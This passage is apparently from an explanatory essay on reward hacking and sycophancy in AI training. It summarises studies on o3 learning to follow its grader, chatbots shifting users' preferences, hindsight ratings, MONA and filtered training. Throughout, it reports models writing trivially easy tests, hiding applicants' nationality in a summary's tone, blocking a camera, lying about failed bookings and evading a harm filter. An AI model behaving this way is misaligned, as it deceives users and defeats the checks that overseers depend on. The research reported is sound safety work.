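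| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version also responded much more strongly than the early one in a second task that gave it a reason to falsify a report. In other experiments, the invented documents were about harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of tasks, the models increasingly followed the grader over users or leadership as training went on. The results changed little when the documents set users against leadership without involving a grader.

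The method has some support from a test on three models that Højmark and colleagues had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. It usually identified whom each model had been trained to please. But on three of four sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The rise during o3's training was also mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks.

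OpenAI did not release these versions of o3, and the grader in the documents was a program that checks code, not a person. The results therefore do not show that chatbots seek human approval in the same way. But a reward model is also an automated grader, and a model that has learned to follow its grader could behave well in tests only because it predicts that honesty will earn a high score.

### When the chatbot changes what people want

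*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption, made so far, that a chatbot's user has fixed wishes. It writes a person's evaluation as R_θ(s, a), where s is the situation, a is the system's action, and θ is the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, and therefore how the person evaluates everything that follows.

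In their example, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. He would rate the first at −100, but it would turn him into a believer who rates each later one at +100. Suppose doing nothing earns zero. Over three steps, showing him conspiracy theories earns

−100 + 100 + 100 = 100.

A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him to believing in conspiracy theories, although he would have objected at the start. Using his original preferences throughout would prevent this. But if he already believed in conspiracy theories when the developer recorded his preferences, the system would try to keep him believing them even if he later changed his mind.

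Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose preferences count.

| Preferences that count | Main cost |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system gains by making the person easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Earlier objections don't count, so manipulation can pay even in one step |
| The person's at the start | The person may not be able to change their mind, or may be miserable pursuing an old goal |
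| Those the person would have had without the system | The system cannot help the person develop better ones |
| The person's at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person's now, with no thought for later | Manipulation that works at once still pays, and the system can do less |
| One set chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it may still change the person |
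| All those the person could come to have, with a veto for each | The only acceptable action may be to do nothing |

They compare ordinary RLHF to counting the person's preferences at the end, since raters judge an answer after it has had a chance to persuade them. An exchange avoids this problem by writing down what counts as the outcome before trading starts. Someone could still change the Paris thermometer's reading by heating it, but that wouldn't change how a degree is defined.

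It is also unclear how far ahead a system should look. A system that plans many steps ahead has more chances to change people and more time to benefit from those changes. But a system that considers only the next click may choose clickbait, because it ignores the resulting loss of trust. Two proposed remedies take opposite approaches. One lets raters see more of an answer's consequences, while the other stops the model from earning rewards for later ones.

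### Asking for the rating later

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had raters wait until they knew how an answer had turned out. Someone shopping for a television with 8K resolution may be delighted when a chatbot says a model has it, but much less happy when the television arrives without it. Waiting for real purchases would be slow, so the researchers had a language model simulate the shopper's decision and its result, then give a rating.

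The researchers' main measure was the value of the purchase. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that failed the shopper's requirement scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid. When the researchers trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while this value fell below zero.

They then tested one chatbot trained each way on 200 people, who shopped for items with assigned requirements.

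| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings are almost identical. A developer who collected only those ratings would have no reason to prefer the chatbot that gave much better advice.

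This remedy resembles delaying a payout until someone can correct the record, as Kalshi could have done with "Earrings" if its rules had allowed corrections. It works well here because a shopper can easily check whether a television has 8K resolution. By contrast, the effects of career or medical advice may take years to appear and are much harder to simulate. The researchers also assigned each shopper's requirement, so the chatbot could not change what the shopper wanted. If it could, a later rating would come from the person it had changed, as in Bob's case.

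### Approving one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, designed a remedy for models that earn rewards through a series of actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model learns to choose the action with the highest

reward now + expected later rewards.

With MONA, the model learns to choose the action with the highest

reward now + approval now,

where approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The model can still carry out a long plan, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer. It gains nothing by preparing to deceive someone later.

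In one test, a model wrote checks for a piece of code and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy checks, so its code scored well but often failed better checks. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured score but wrote better code.

A second test used invented loan applications in which nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model had to summarize each application without mentioning nationality, then decide using only the summary. With ordinary training, it hid the nationality in the summary's tone. In one pair of applications, it described identical finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA did not do this, and made about the best decisions possible without knowing nationality. In a third test, a toy grid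 world, ordinary training led an agent to block a camera so it could collect a reward twice, and MONA prevented this too.

MONA is similar to barring insiders from a market, because it gives the model no incentive to influence later rewards. The model is still rewarded for the overseer's approval of the current step, so MONA does not prevent flattery in a single answer.

The approval also has to come from judgement rather than results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of a model made from each summary, the model writing the summaries again learned to hide nationality in their tone. They therefore criticise hindsight ratings, which also depend on results. Their objection is strong for an agent that can take many actions and affect how people check its work. It is weaker for the shopping chatbot, which could not alter the simulated television. MONA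 also would not have stopped that chatbot from lying about the television.

MONA also prevents a model from learning good strategies that its overseer does not understand. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues thought this drawback too serious to justify using MONA on the systems of the time, and recommended better monitoring instead.

### Separate raters and mixed signals

A developer can also use paid raters whom the model knows nothing about. Williams and colleagues point out that the model then cannot target one rater's weaknesses and can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Bettors could threaten Fabian because they knew he had written the report. Anonymity would have protected him from threats, but not from a convincing forgery. Similarly, Williams and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF taught models to mislead paid raters about facts and computer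 code.

Another option is to combine several signals, as OpenAI does, which resembles settling a contract on several sources. A small change to a working mixture can have a large effect on what a model learns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest answer scores 0.8 on a test of accuracy and 0.6 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval makes up 30% of the reward, the honest answer earns more, 0.74 to 0.69. At 50%, the flattering answer earns more, 0.75 to 0.70. Each answer's reward changes gradually as the weight on approval rises, but the answer that earns more switches at 40%.

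Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even at 75% of the data, these examples reduced the harmful encouragement only slightly. The examples did improve the model's results on standard safety tests, which could make a developer overconfident.

A veto is stricter than an average, because a high score from users cannot outweigh it. It is like a rule that a war contract pays only if two maps both show that a town has fallen. Williams and colleagues had a second language model remove conversations it judged harmful from the chatbot's training data. This often reduced harmful behaviour, and in the booking task it stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings. But the chatbot learned to talk customers out of travelling instead, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination. The second model often failed to flag this as harmful, and customers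 would have found it harder to notice than a missing ticket.
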